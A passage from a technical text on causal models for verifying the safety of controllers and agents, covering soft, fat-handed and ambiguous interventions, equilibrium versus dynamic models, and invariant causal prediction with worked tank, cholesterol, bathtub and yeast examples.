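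4. The number −2 captures everything about the new cooling that matters to the temperature.
5. The model's equations describe the period over which the command will act.

Conditions 1 to 3 restate Eberhardt and Scheines's definition. Conditions 4 and 5 concern the choice of variables, which the definition takes for granted.

Agents often break condition 2 because they choose commands based on what they observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as an appropriately exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action. A lightning strike can therefore be an intervention, and a carefully planned act can fail to be one. Suppose electricity costs more when the load D is high, and the controller saves money by following the rule A = −D. It then commands −2 only when the load is 2, and the temperature at those times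 has mean 2 · 2 + 2 = 6 and variance 1. The chance of exceeding 4 is therefore about 98 per cent, compared with 19 per cent under do(A = −2).

The verifier can fix this by treating the controller's whole rule as a soft intervention. The model must then include everything the rule responds to that is also relevant to the outcome. A thermostat responds to few such variables, but an agent that reads price feeds, weather reports and email may respond to many that the model leaves out.

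Soft interventions also leave confounding in place. Suppose the operators keep their habit but add one unit of cooling, so that A = D + N_A + 1. The mean temperature falls from 0 to −1, so comparing the periods before and after the change gives the true effect of one unit. But the slope of T on A within the new logs is still +0.5, because the load still drives the cooling. Comparing hours of high and low cooling after the change therefore gives the same wrong answer as before.

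### Deciding whether an act was the intervention

Settling by experiment whether a command is the intervention in the model is harder than it looks. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show why in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* They imagine two researchers, Omar and Sofia, who have data on quantities X and Y with variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1. The data fit both a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. Sofia is sure that X causes Y, so she predicts that setting Y to 5 will leave the distribution of X unchanged. Omar does something and finds Y at 5 and X at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on X too. He tries again until Y is 5 and X has its old distribution. Sofia accepts this as an intervention on Y alone and concludes that her model is confirmed.

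Sofia would have rejected any act whose result disagreed with her prediction, so no act could have refuted her. Someone who believed that Y causes X would expect X to have a mean of 2.5 after do(Y = 5), and could say that Omar's last attempt was the one that disturbed X.

Sofia's rule comes from the mathematics. An act counts as an intervention on certain variables if those variables get the new mechanisms, all the others keep their old distributions given their parents, and no dependence appears that the graph rules out. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an act meets these conditions exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts. Under this rule, every model that fits the logs therefore passes every experimental test. This result formalizes the reason given in the previous section for naming an intervention's targets in advance.

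The circularity is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that a rule for matching acts with interventions might reasonably meet:

- whatever behaves like an intervention in the model counts as that intervention;
- no act counts as two interventions with different predicted results;
- the matching does not depend on which other interventions the analyst considers;
- an act that creates dependencies the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

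Any rule that meets all four requirements is the same as the circular rule for every act that changes the distribution. To get a model that experiments can refute, the analyst has to give up at least one requirement, for example by insisting that every act targets a single variable, or that only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention counts. The second option fits the paper's example of people who are paid to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week and take up hard exercise to make up for it, since few would call that an experiment on smoking alone.

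Stricter rules are harder for a model to satisfy, and the difficulty grows with the number of acts available. A model that predicts correctly for a small set of acts may fail when the set grows, because its prediction for any new act could be wrong. The world model of an agent with many possible acts must therefore be correct in more cases than a thermostat's.

A safety case should state which commands count as which interventions before anyone tests them, and it should describe the commands by their hardware and settings, never by their results. Otherwise the engineer can explain away any bad test by saying that the command was not really do(A = −2). Jørgensen and colleagues think this problem is becoming more pressing because a language model may now propose an experiment that a human scientist carries out, and the two may not share the conventions that usually settle what "change only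 Y" means. Interventions on language models themselves are also ambiguous. For example, developers could try to make a model more honest through human feedback or through a written constitution, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

### Acts that change several mechanisms at once

Researchers call an act fat-handed when it changes several mechanisms at once, as a thick finger presses two keys. Suppose the tank's coolant pump also cools the upstream process that supplies the load. Slowing the pump then raises the load by half a unit for each unit of cooling the tank loses, so the command that lowers the cooling to −2 also raises the mean load from 0 to 1. The mean temperature becomes 2 · 1 + 2 = 4, which is the limit, so the chance of exceeding it is 50 per cent rather than the 19 per cent calculated for do(A = −2).

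The temperature equation still holds. The verifier's mistake was to replace only one factor of the product when the command changed two. A verifier who knows both targets can replace P(a | d) and P(d) together, keep P(t | a, d), and get the right figure. Causal models can therefore handle fat-handed acts in principle, but it is difficult to know all the targets.

Experiments on the command do not necessarily reveal the second target. If engineers vary the pump speed at random, they will find that the tank is two degrees cooler for each extra unit of cooling. One degree comes from the cooling and the other from the lighter load. Two degrees is the correct effect of using the pump, but a valve that changes only the cooling would lower the temperature by one degree per unit.

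Fat-handed acts also interfere with learning the model. Eberhardt and Scheines calculate how many experiments it takes to discover a causal graph, assuming no unmeasured common causes, no cycles and no sampling error. For eight variables, seven experiments are enough if each targets one variable, and in the worst case all seven are necessary. If one experiment can target several variables, four experiments are enough with hard interventions and one is enough with soft interventions. These counts assume that the interventions on different variables are independent. A fat-handed act produces correlated interventions, and Eberhardt and Scheines warn in a footnote that their results then do not hold in general.

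Later methods can recover unknown targets. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) reports that researchers solve the fat-hand problem by adding intervention nodes to the graph and working out from the data which variables they point to. In the tank, the logs would show that the mean load moved to 1 after the command, if somebody recorded the load. The method needs data from the act itself, so it can help only with commands the engineers have already tried.

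### Manipulations with no single effect

Condition 4 fails when a variable can be given the same value in several ways that have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such manipulations ambiguous. In their hypothetical example, researchers find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend lowering it. But total cholesterol has two components, LDL, which tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it. The table gives the example's invented risks. The shares follow from the example's assumption that 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other.

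| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | high | high | 8% | 30% |

Among people whose total cholesterol is medium, 61 per cent have heart disease. A treatment that brings total cholesterol to medium does not lead to a single level of risk, because the risk depends on the resulting levels of HDL and LDL. It becomes 10 per cent if the treatment leaves HDL high and LDL low, and 80 per cent if it leaves HDL low and LDL high. The risk in the whole population is 48 per cent, so bringing total cholesterol to medium may help or harm.

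Spirtes and Scheines consider how an analyst should answer when asked for the effect of bringing total cholesterol to a target level. The analyst could honestly give the whole range of risk, 10 to 80 per cent, or say "can't tell", or could put probabilities on the different ways of reaching the target. Spirtes and Scheines call it misleading to report one possible figure as if it were the only one. A randomised trial of one drug would do this, because it would give a definite risk without showing that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite effect on the heart.

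A verifier would naturally use the range, because a world model that over-approximates the possible outcomes still supports a sound proof. The verifier would assume a risk of 80 per cent. But calculating the range requires knowing that the components exist, and Spirtes and Scheines think it quite plausible that the person doing the manipulation often would not know about them.

Standard causal discovery algorithms can make this worse. Suppose HDL also affects another disease, whose risk is 20 per cent when HDL is low and 90 per cent when it is high. An algorithm that assumes all manipulations are unambiguous concludes from data like these that changing total cholesterol has no effect on that disease. But a drug that changes the total through HDL changes the risk greatly. A version of the algorithm that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell".

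An ambiguous manipulation can still have a definite effect on a particular outcome. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that the risk of heart disease is 30 per cent for both ways of having medium cholesterol. Every treatment that brings the total to medium then gives the same risk of heart disease, although the risk of the other disease is still either 20 or 90 per cent. Total cholesterol is therefore an adequate variable for a safety specification that covers only heart disease, but not for one that covers both diseases. Even for heart disease, it is adequate only because two risks are exactly equal, the kind of coincidence that discovery algorithms usually assume does not occur.

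### When a coarse model is a faithful summary

Almost every variable in a practical world model is coarse in this way. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that even "the patient had cataract surgery" covers different surgeons, equipment and times of day. A useful test of a coarse model compares it with a finer one. Let τ be the function that turns a state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one, for instance by adding HDL and LDL. Let ω pair each intervention i that someone might carry out in the fine model with an intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model is a faithful summary if, for every such i,

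distribution of τ(fine variables) after i = distribution of the coarse variables after ω(i).

Intervening on the details and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues published a condition of this kind in 2017. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed a series of stricter ones, partly because a convenient choice of probability distribution could hide differences between the models. In their stricter versions, the summary map τ also determines which interventions correspond, so the modeller cannot choose the pairing.

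A numerical example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows how demanding the condition is. LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score for heart disease is 2 · LDL − HDL plus noise. In the data, the expected score is half the total (LDL + HDL), so a coarse model based on the total predicts that raising it by 1 raises the score by 0.5. But raising LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, and raising HDL by 1 lowers it by 1. The coarse model is right if an act raises both components equally, because a higher total in the data reflects, on average, equal increases in both. A hospital could rely on the model if its treatments always did this, but not once it introduced a drug that affected LDL alone.

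A coarse variable can also cause trouble when the act on the detailed variables does not set them to fixed values. For example, a diet that cuts LDL and HDL by a fifth each is a soft intervention on both, even if a modeller would like to treat it as setting total cholesterol. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which applies these ideas to the inner workings of neural networks, therefore extends the theory to soft interventions and to a more general class called interventionals.

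An agent chooses how to carry out an intervention, and that choice can make a model's prediction wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues describe six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two positions on the left and one on the right give a reward of +1, and the others give −1. A model that records only the side predicts a reward of +1 with probability 2/3 on the left and 1/3 on the right. These predictions are correct for someone who picks a side and then a position at random. But the nearest position on the left gives −1, and the nearest on the right gives +1. An agent that takes the shortest route to its chosen side will therefore get −1 every time it goes left, even though the model predicts a better chance of +1 there.

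An effect estimated from logs is an average over the many ways people performed the action. An agent that minimises cost or effort tends to repeat one of those ways, so the average no longer applies. A verifier can either bound the outcome over all the ways available to the agent, as with the 80 per cent risk, or restrict the agent to the ways the model describes correctly.

### A bathtub at rest

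Condition 5 concerns time. Many data sets record systems after they have settled down, and a model fitted to such data describes the resting state. Water runs into a bathtub at 10 litres a minute, and the drain lets out 2 litres a minute for each centimetre of depth. Each litre raises the level by one centimetre. The depth therefore changes at the rate

inflow − outflow = 10 − 2 × depth,

and it settles at 5 centimetres, where outflow equals inflow.

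An analyst who sees only settled tubs, with various inflows and drains, might propose two equations:

- outflow = inflow
- depth = outflow / 2

This model has the arrows inflow → outflow → depth. The order follows Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon's 1994 account of causal ordering, which arranges variables by the sequence in which the equations determine them. At rest, the inflow determines the outflow, and the outflow and the drain together then determine the depth. An alternative model has the equations depth = inflow / 2 and outflow = 2 × depth, so its arrows run inflow → depth → outflow. The table compares the two models with what the tub does.

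| Act | Model in which outflow causes depth | Model in which depth causes outflow | The tub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the inflow to 12 | outflow 12, depth 6 | outflow 12, depth 6 | outflow 12, depth 6 |
| Widen the drain, to 4 litres a minute per centimetre | outflow 10, depth 2.5 | outflow 20, depth 5 | outflow jumps to 20, then settles at 10 with depth 2.5 |
| Hold the depth at 8 by adding water from a hose | outflow 10 | outflow 16 | outflow 16 |
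| Replace the drain with a pump that removes 8 litres a minute | depth 4 | depth 5 | depth rises by 2 centimetres a minute |

The model in which outflow causes depth correctly predicts the effect of changing the inflow and the lasting effect of changing the drain, but not the effect of holding the depth fixed. The equation outflow = inflow holds only when the depth is free to rise or fall until the flows match. If a hose holds the depth at 8, the drain lets out 2 × 8 = 16 litres a minute, and the hose supplies 6 of them. In Haavelmo's terms, the equation has little autonomy.

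The model in which depth causes outflow correctly predicts the effect of the hose but not that of a new drain. The drain's width determines the 2 in both of the model's equations, so a new drain changes two mechanisms at once, much as a change in geometry does in Cartwright's carburettor. A verifier who changes only the outflow equation predicts 20 litres a minute, which is correct only for the first instant. Blom and Mooij study systems like this one, in which a quantity returns to its earlier value after a disturbance, and call this behaviour perfect adaptation. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) discusses their work together with Iwasaki and Simon's.

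While the pump runs, inflow exceeds outflow by 2 litres a minute, so a tub with sides of 20 centimetres overflows after seven and a half minutes. Both models wrongly predict that the water will stay shallow.

### Fixing a variable and letting it go

Dash's thesis, *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (2003), gives a general account of the error. Dash considers two operations on a model, do and equilibration, which turns a model of change into a model of the resting state. The tub's outflow is 10 if the modeller lets the tub settle and then sets the depth in the resulting equations, but 16 if the modeller sets the depth before letting the tub settle. Dash argues in the thesis, and again in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005), that equilibrium models are safe for causal reasoning only when the order of the two operations makes no difference.

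An earlier paper by Dash and Druzdzel (2001) proves that a general class of equilibrium models without cycles cannot meet this requirement. Every model in the class also contains variables whose manipulation makes the system unstable, so that it has no equilibrium. The pump is an example. For safety this is the worse failure, because the model gives a reassuring number for a state that the system will never reach.

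Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, rejects Dash's conclusion that such models are defective. Some systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when somebody fixes a certain variable and one for when they let it go. He sees no basis for preferring either, and argues that a model that fails to predict interventions on particular variables can be just as adequate as one that predicts them. On his view, the analyst who wrote outflow → depth for the bathtub did not misunderstand causation, but the model is useful only alongside a list of the variables that nobody will fix. A verifier could accept that for a bathtub with only a tap to turn, but an agent may fix variables that people usually let go.

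Even "hold the depth at 8" can describe more than one intervention. Instead of using a hose, someone could fit a float that narrows the drain until it passes only 1.25 litres a minute per centimetre. The tub then settles at a depth of 8 with an outflow of 10, as the equilibrium model predicts. The hose suspends the balance between inflow and outflow, while the float changes the drain's law. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes such interventions by specifying both the variable set and the equation replaced. In its examples, sealing a tub at a given depth leaves the distribution of outflow given pressure the same as when the tub happens to have that depth. Cutting down the side so that the water overflows reverses the causal order, which then runs from depth to pressure to outflow.

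The graph of an equilibrium model does not contain this information. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) concludes that one common kind of equilibrium graph has no causal interpretation on its own, because it does not specify which experiment an intervention on one of its variables represents. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) finds that the graph does not show the effect of one intervention on the bathtub's depth, although calculating it from the equations gives a unique answer.

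One repair is to record which variable's rate of change each equilibrium equation came from. In the bathtub, outflow = inflow came from the equation for the depth, so a modeller who holds the depth fixed with a hose deletes outflow = inflow, keeps the drain's law and gets 16. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) reviews a line of work by Joris Mooij and collaborators that began with equations labelled in this way. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) shows how an SCM without time arises from the equilibrium behaviour of differential equations.

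The repair has limits because SCMs cannot completely represent every dynamical system at equilibrium, as *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) shows. The paper proposes causal constraints models, which specify the interventions under which each constraint holds. This format also suits laws such as the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. Heating a gas raises its pressure in a rigid vessel and its volume under a free piston, but the law alone does not determine which will happen.

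### What a model of the dynamics buys and costs

A dynamic model of the tub has one equation for the rate at which the depth changes and one for the drain. It does not include the equation outflow = inflow, so the verifier cannot wrongly hold that relation fixed. Holding the depth constant with a hose replaces the depth equation and leaves the drain equation, which gives an outflow of 16. Installing the pump replaces the drain equation and leaves the depth equation, so the depth rises steadily. Modularity holds here because each equation describes one physical process.

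The dynamic model also shows what happens before the system reaches a new resting state. When somebody widens the drain, the outflow after t minutes is 10 + 10e^(−4t) litres a minute. If the pipe below can carry only 15 litres a minute, it is overloaded for the first ten seconds. A verifier with the equilibrium model would compare only the final outflow of 10 with the pipe's limit of 15 and certify the change.

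These benefits require information that logs of settled systems do not contain. A tub with a base ten times as large would settle at the same depth with the same outflow but take ten times as long, so no number of measurements taken at rest can distinguish the two tubs. Equilibrium data are also insufficient for noisy systems. According to *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026), the distribution after an intervention depends on which process produced the observed equilibrium, and for some processes no equilibrium may exist after the intervention.

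Measurements therefore have to follow the system over time, at suitable intervals. Beretta describes an example from work by Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf in which X is fresh noise at every step and Y is half the previous value of X plus its own noise. X causes Y, but their values at any one moment are independent, so an analyst with only snapshots would conclude that they were unconnected. Verification also takes more work, because a proof about a dynamic model must cover whole trajectories from every possible starting state and establish that the system stays stable.

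An act that looks like a safe restriction may destabilize a system by breaking the feedback that kept it steady. Beretta gives the example of a model of a cart that moves to keep a pendulum upright. At each step, apart from noise, the cart's new position is −0.71 times the pendulum's last angle, and the new angle is 0.71 times the cart's last position plus 1.41 times the last angle. Left alone, the system recovers from disturbances. If someone fixes the cart at zero, the angle grows by a factor of 1.41 per step, or 32 over ten steps.

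Beretta represents do(X = x) as the limit of a softer act, a force that pulls the variable towards x, as the strength of that force goes to infinity. In this model, the system becomes unstable once the strength of a pull on the cart passes only about 0.21, while a pull on the angle leaves it stable at any strength. A developer who finds the system stable under a gentle version of an intervention has therefore not shown that the full version is safe.

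The same thesis gives conditions under which the simpler model is enough. For stable linear processes, it constructs an SCM with the same graph and the same long-run response to a sustained intervention, provided the system remains stable under that intervention. The system is sure to remain stable if there are no feedback loops between variables, though each variable may depend on its own past. A verifier who can establish this, and whose specification concerns only the resting state, can use the SCM instead of a dynamic model.

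The equilibrium model describes only the resting state, which often rules this out. Beretta gives the example of a government that fixes the number of births per year. If nothing else changes, the population eventually has the same number of people at every age, but this takes about 110 years. The equilibrium model correctly predicts that final state but gives no information about the workforce or the pension system during the century before it.

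## Invariant causal prediction: finding causes by what stays stable across settings

The tank examples started from a known temperature equation. An engineer more often starts from logs and has to work out which logged variables belong in that equation. Modularity can help identify them. If the physics of the tank stays the same while operators, sites and loads differ, the same temperature equation should fit the logs from several plants, while most other relations should vary between plants.

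Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical method, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It looks for the direct causes of one target variable by testing which sets of predictors have the same relation to the target in every environment. An environment is a setting that supplied part of the data, such as an experiment, a site or a period.

### The assumption, the tests and the guarantee

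Let Y be the target and X₁, …, X_p the candidate predictors. The invariance assumption says that some set S* of the predictors satisfies, in every environment,

Y = μ + (weighted sum of the predictors in S*) + ε.

The intercept μ, the weights and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and ε is independent of the predictors in S*. The predictors may have any distribution, which may differ between environments. By the earlier result on linear SCMs, the direct causes of Y satisfy the assumption if the logs include all of them and no environment intervenes on Y. The analyst does not need to know which other variables each environment intervenes on, or how.

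For any candidate set S, the null hypothesis H_S is that the assumption holds with S in place of S*. The method has two steps.

1. Test H_S at level α for every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set.
2. Report the variables that belong to every set that passed.

The paper offers two tests. The slower one leaves out each environment in turn, fits a regression to the others, and checks whether the regression's errors on the omitted environment are larger than chance would explain. The faster one fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

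Write Ŝ for the reported set. Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the test is valid, meaning that it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

H_S* is true by assumption, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test does not reject it, S* is one of the sets whose intersection is Ŝ, so Ŝ lies inside S*.

The analyst may run thousands of tests without correcting for their number, because the proof depends only on the test of S*. Wrong results for the other sets can enlarge or shrink the output, but they cannot add a false cause as long as S* passes. To get a confidence region for the weights, the analyst computes one from the pooled data for each set that passes and takes the union. The union contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − 2α, since it can miss them only if the test rejects S* or the region for S* does not contain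 them.

The guarantee rules out false causes but not missed ones, so reporting no causes always satisfies it. With a single environment, the method reports none, apart from testing errors. The hypothesis for the empty set is that Y has the same distribution in every environment, which is trivially true when there is only one. The empty set is therefore accepted, and because the method reports only variables that appear in every accepted set, its report is empty.

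With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the intersection of the invariant sets, and so reveal more causes, but can never shrink it. A set that is invariant across all the environments is also invariant across any group of them, so a new environment can rule out sets but never add one. Intersecting fewer sets never gives a smaller result. In a finite sample, an extra environment can make the method miss a cause it would otherwise have found, because the slower test divides α by the number of environments and so becomes less likely to reject.

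### The tank in three plants

Suppose a second plant has an identical tank, but its operators save electricity by cooling less when the load is high, so that A = −D + N_A. Substituting this into T = 2D − A + N_T gives T = 3D − N_A + N_T. The covariance of A with T is −3 − 1/3 = −10/3, the variance of A is still 4/3, and the slope of T on A is −2.5. In a third plant, the operators cool the tank as they do in the first, but the load varies twice as widely. The table gives the regression weights in each plant and, for the empty set, the variance of the temperature.

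| Predictors of T | First plant | Second plant | Third plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (variance of T) | 2.3 | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| A | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.85 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A and D | −1 and 2 | −1 and 2 | −1 and 2 |

With data from the first two plants, only {A, D} passes, so ICP returns both cooling (A) and load (D) as causes, with the correct weights. With the first and third plants, both {D} and {A, D} pass, so ICP returns only load, the variable the two sets share. Adding the second plant rules out {D}, and ICP again returns both causes.

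A verifier can use the sets that passed even when the method reports few causes, because with high probability one of those sets is right. For example, with the first and third plants and the proposal to hold the cooling at −2 in the first, the model with D alone gives T a mean of 0 and a variance of 7/3, so the chance of exceeding 4 degrees is about 0.4 per cent. The model with A and D gives 19 per cent. A verifier who checks the specification against every model that passed and keeps the worst figure gets the right answer without knowing which model is true.

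The choice of test can change which sets are accepted. A regression of T on A, fitted to equal numbers of records from the first two plants, has a slope of −1. The residual is T + A = 2D + N_T, which has mean 0 and variance 5 in both plants, so the faster test accepts {A}. It also accepts {D}, by the same kind of coincidence. Since {A} and {D} have nothing in common, the reported set is empty. The slower test detects the difference between the plants, because a regression fitted to the second plant has a residual variance of 2 there but an error variance of 14 when it predicts the first.

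These plants also show that one collection of environments does not work for every target. If the engineer makes the cooling the target, the first two plants differ in exactly the mechanism under study. The cooling has the same variance in both, so the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes. A world model needs all of its mechanisms, so for each one the engineer has to find environments where the others changed and it did not.

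### Which environments are informative

Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, ICP finds all the direct causes if each variable except the target has an environment with an intervention on that variable alone. A single extra environment is also enough if it randomly disturbs the noise of all these variables at once. Fewer interventions are often enough. If one direct cause receives arrows from all the others, a single intervention on it generally reveals the whole set. In the tank, cooling is such a cause, because it directly affects temperature and the load acts on it.

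ICP can find the causes of Y only if the interventions change Y's distribution. Suppose Y = B + C + N_Y and C = −B + N_C, where B and N_C have the same distribution with mean 0. Without intervention, Y = N_C + N_Y. Setting B to 0 gives the same expression, and setting C to 0 gives Y = B + N_Y, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP misses both causes. The theorem excludes interventions like these, which set a variable to its usual mean.

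According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026), when the environments are rich enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its effects. The direct causes form the smallest such set, and adding irrelevant variables to it keeps it invariant. Some environments must change relations that involve effects of Y, and some must change relations that omit a cause. An experimental design can meet either requirement without the other. The second can fail when a mechanism saturates, as when a shift in one cause pushes Y to a ceiling at which shifts in the other causes no longer alter it.

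Analysts can also create environments by splitting the data from one setting, as long as the target does not affect the variable they split by. If an engineer divides the first plant's logs into hours of high and low load, {D} and {A, D} both pass and ICP correctly returns the load. Dividing the hours by temperature, the target, would be a mistake because it would change the target's relation to its causes. Peters and colleagues split records of 4,739 American pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college. Of 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed. The 90 per cent intervals excluded zero for only two variables, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree. Nobody knows the true causes, so this example illustrates the method but does not test it.

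### Yeast genes

A better test needs interventions that the analyst holds back. Peters and colleagues found them in a yeast data set that records the activity levels of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other, and asked which other genes influence each gene's activity.

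To check predictions against deletions that had not been used to make them, they divided the deletions into three groups and searched for a gene's effects only in the two groups that did not include its own deletion. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, since deleting that gene is an intervention on the target. A preliminary regression picked ten candidate causes for each target, and ICP tested sets of up to three of them. They discarded a target if no set fitted its data reasonably well.

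The faster test produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked against the deletion strains. A pair counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause moved the target's activity into the top or bottom 1 per cent of its values in ordinary yeast. Six of the eight were correct, whereas a random guess would be correct 9.2 per cent of the time. Two methods that search for a whole causal graph got two right among their eight strongest findings, and rankings by correlation got one or two.

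The study is encouraging but small, and its results depended on the settings. With a lower standard for how well a model had to fit, the faster test made 21 checkable findings, of which nine were correct, while the slower test made seven, of which six were correct. Two of the original eight findings were also wrong, although the error rate had been set so that the chance of even one false finding would be about 1 per cent if all the assumptions held. The study lists chance fluctuations, nonlinear effects, hidden variables, faulty experiments and errors in the check itself as possible explanations. The check also counts indirect effects as correct, so it does not establish that the method found direct causes.

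The error control worked in simulations, where the true causes are known. Peters and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets in each of 100 scenarios. ICP kept its rate of false reports at or below 5 per cent, while every rival method reached 40 per cent or more in some scenario. ICP was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 scenarios, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

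### Hidden causes and changes to the target

Now suppose that nobody logged the load. In the first two plants, the only candidate sets are then the empty set and {A}. The empty set fails because the variance of T differs between the plants, and {A} fails because the slope of T on A differs. No subset of the logged variables satisfies the invariance assumption, so Theorem 1 no longer applies.

When the method rejects every set, what it should report is a matter of convention. Peters and colleagues report the empty set. Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, report all the variables, because they hold that a variable should be excluded only if some invariant set omits it. For the tank, their convention gives {A}, which happens to be correct. If the logs also contained a gauge that reads the temperature, the report would include the gauge, even though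 it causes nothing in the tank. An engineer should treat the rejection of every set as a warning that a cause is missing or that some environment changed the target's mechanism.

Peters and colleagues also give a version for hidden confounders. It requires only that some weights give the residual the same distribution in every environment, and no longer that the residual be independent of the predictors. In the tank example, T − bA has the same variance in the first two plants only if b = −1, when it equals 2D + N_T. The coincidence that made the faster test go wrong therefore identifies the true effect of cooling, although nobody recorded the load. An ordinary instrumental-variable analysis, which uses an outside influence on the cause to get round a confounder, could not use these plants, because it relies on differences in average cooling and the averages are equal.

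The method also assumes that the hidden variable has the same distribution in every environment. If the load in the second plant varies twice as widely as in the first, two values of b equalise the variances, −5/3 and −7, and both are wrong. A verifier who used −5/3 would overestimate the effect of extra cooling by two thirds. The method also takes far more computation, since the analyst can no longer find the weights by regression and may have to try a grid of values.

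A hidden confounder does not always make every set fail. Suppose the plants differ only in a timetable that partly determines the cooling, and that the load is again hidden. The temperature then has the same relation to the timetable in every plant, whether or not the cooling is also known. The sets {timetable} and {timetable, cooling} pass and {cooling} fails, so ICP reports the timetable, an indirect cause. Peters and colleagues prove that, barring exact coincidences and sampling error, every variable ICP reports influences the target, though some may do so only indirectly.

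Interventions on the target are usually easier to notice. If a blockage in some plant halves the effect of cooling, the pair {A, D} has different weights there and fails the invariance test along with every other set. An analyst who suspects that at most one environment had such a change can accept any set that is invariant across all the environments but one. With the first two plants and a blocked copy of the first, only {A, D} passes, because its weights agree in the two unblocked plants and no other set's weights agree in any two plants. This method needs enough environments, because with two plants and one permitted exception, every set passes.

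### Nonlinear mechanisms and records over time

For nonlinear mechanisms, the null hypothesis becomes that the conditional distribution of Y given the predictors in S is the same in every environment. Equivalently, Y is independent of the environment given those predictors. The proof of Theorem 1 applies unchanged, but valid tests are harder to construct.

Patel notes that no nonparametric test of this kind of independence is valid for all distributions. Patel found that two natural tests with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent rejected true hypotheses in 49.3 and 100 per cent of cases. The design Patel preferred came closer to 5 per cent but still exceeded it. The guarantee depends on the test of S* having its nominal error rate, so a user of nonlinear ICP should check the test on simulated data that resemble the real data before reporting a confidence level of 1 − α.

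The nonlinear hypothesis also concerns only values that occur in more than one environment. If one plant always runs at low load and another at high load, they have no load in common, so every set that includes the load passes, even if the second tank has a blockage.

In 2019, Niklas Pfister and colleagues extended the method to time-ordered data without labelled environments. They test whether the relation between the target and a set of predictors changes over time. An engineer could use this test if the operators had changed their habits at some unrecorded date. But if scale builds up in the pipes during the same period, the temperature equation itself drifts, and even the set of true causes should fail the test once there are enough data to detect the drift.

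### Getting more out of the tests

ICP often identifies no causes. According to *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), test-based methods can be too cautious when selecting variables and may lose power in finite samples. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, say that the set of variables ICP returns easily becomes empty when there are too few interventions.

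ICP loses information when it takes the intersection of the accepted sets. Li and Goeman recover some of it with a lower bound on the number of true causes in any group R of variables. The bound is the smallest number of variables that R shares with any accepted set. It holds whenever S* is accepted, so it is correct for all groups at once with probability at least 1 − α. If the faster test accepted {A}, {D} and {A, D}, ICP reports no causes, but every accepted set contains A or D, so the engineer may conclude that cooling, load or both affect the temperature.

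In one of Li and Goeman's simulated data sets, eight of ten variables were true causes. At an error level of 20 per cent, ICP reported one of them. The bound also showed, for example, that at least three of the variables 1, 4, 6 and 9 were causes, which was correct because all but variable 6 were. The bound needs no assumptions beyond those of ICP and keeps everything that ICP reports.

Li and Goeman also relax the guarantee, limiting the expected share of false causes among those reported rather than the chance of reporting any false cause. In the same data set, they then reported seven variables, two of them false. This may suit a biologist choosing which genes to study next. It suits a verifier less well, although neither guarantee protects against the most dangerous error for a verifier, which is missing a cause.

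Other recent methods replace the accept-or-reject step. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes Bayesian invariant prediction, a 2025 method by Wu and colleagues that attaches an on-off indicator to each variable and infers which indicators are on. Joint Causal Inference has a broader aim than ICP, which looks only for the causes of a single target. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that the method gives the environment its own nodes in the causal graph, like the intervention nodes for fat-handed acts, so that analysts can learn which mechanisms an environment altered.

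### The cost of the search

With p predictors there are 2^p sets to test, so 30 predictors give about a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest ways to shorten the search. The analyst can stop as soon as the empty set passes or two accepted sets have no variables in common, because the method will then report no causes. Otherwise, the full search is usually unavoidable unless the analyst first screens out variables or limits the size of the sets.

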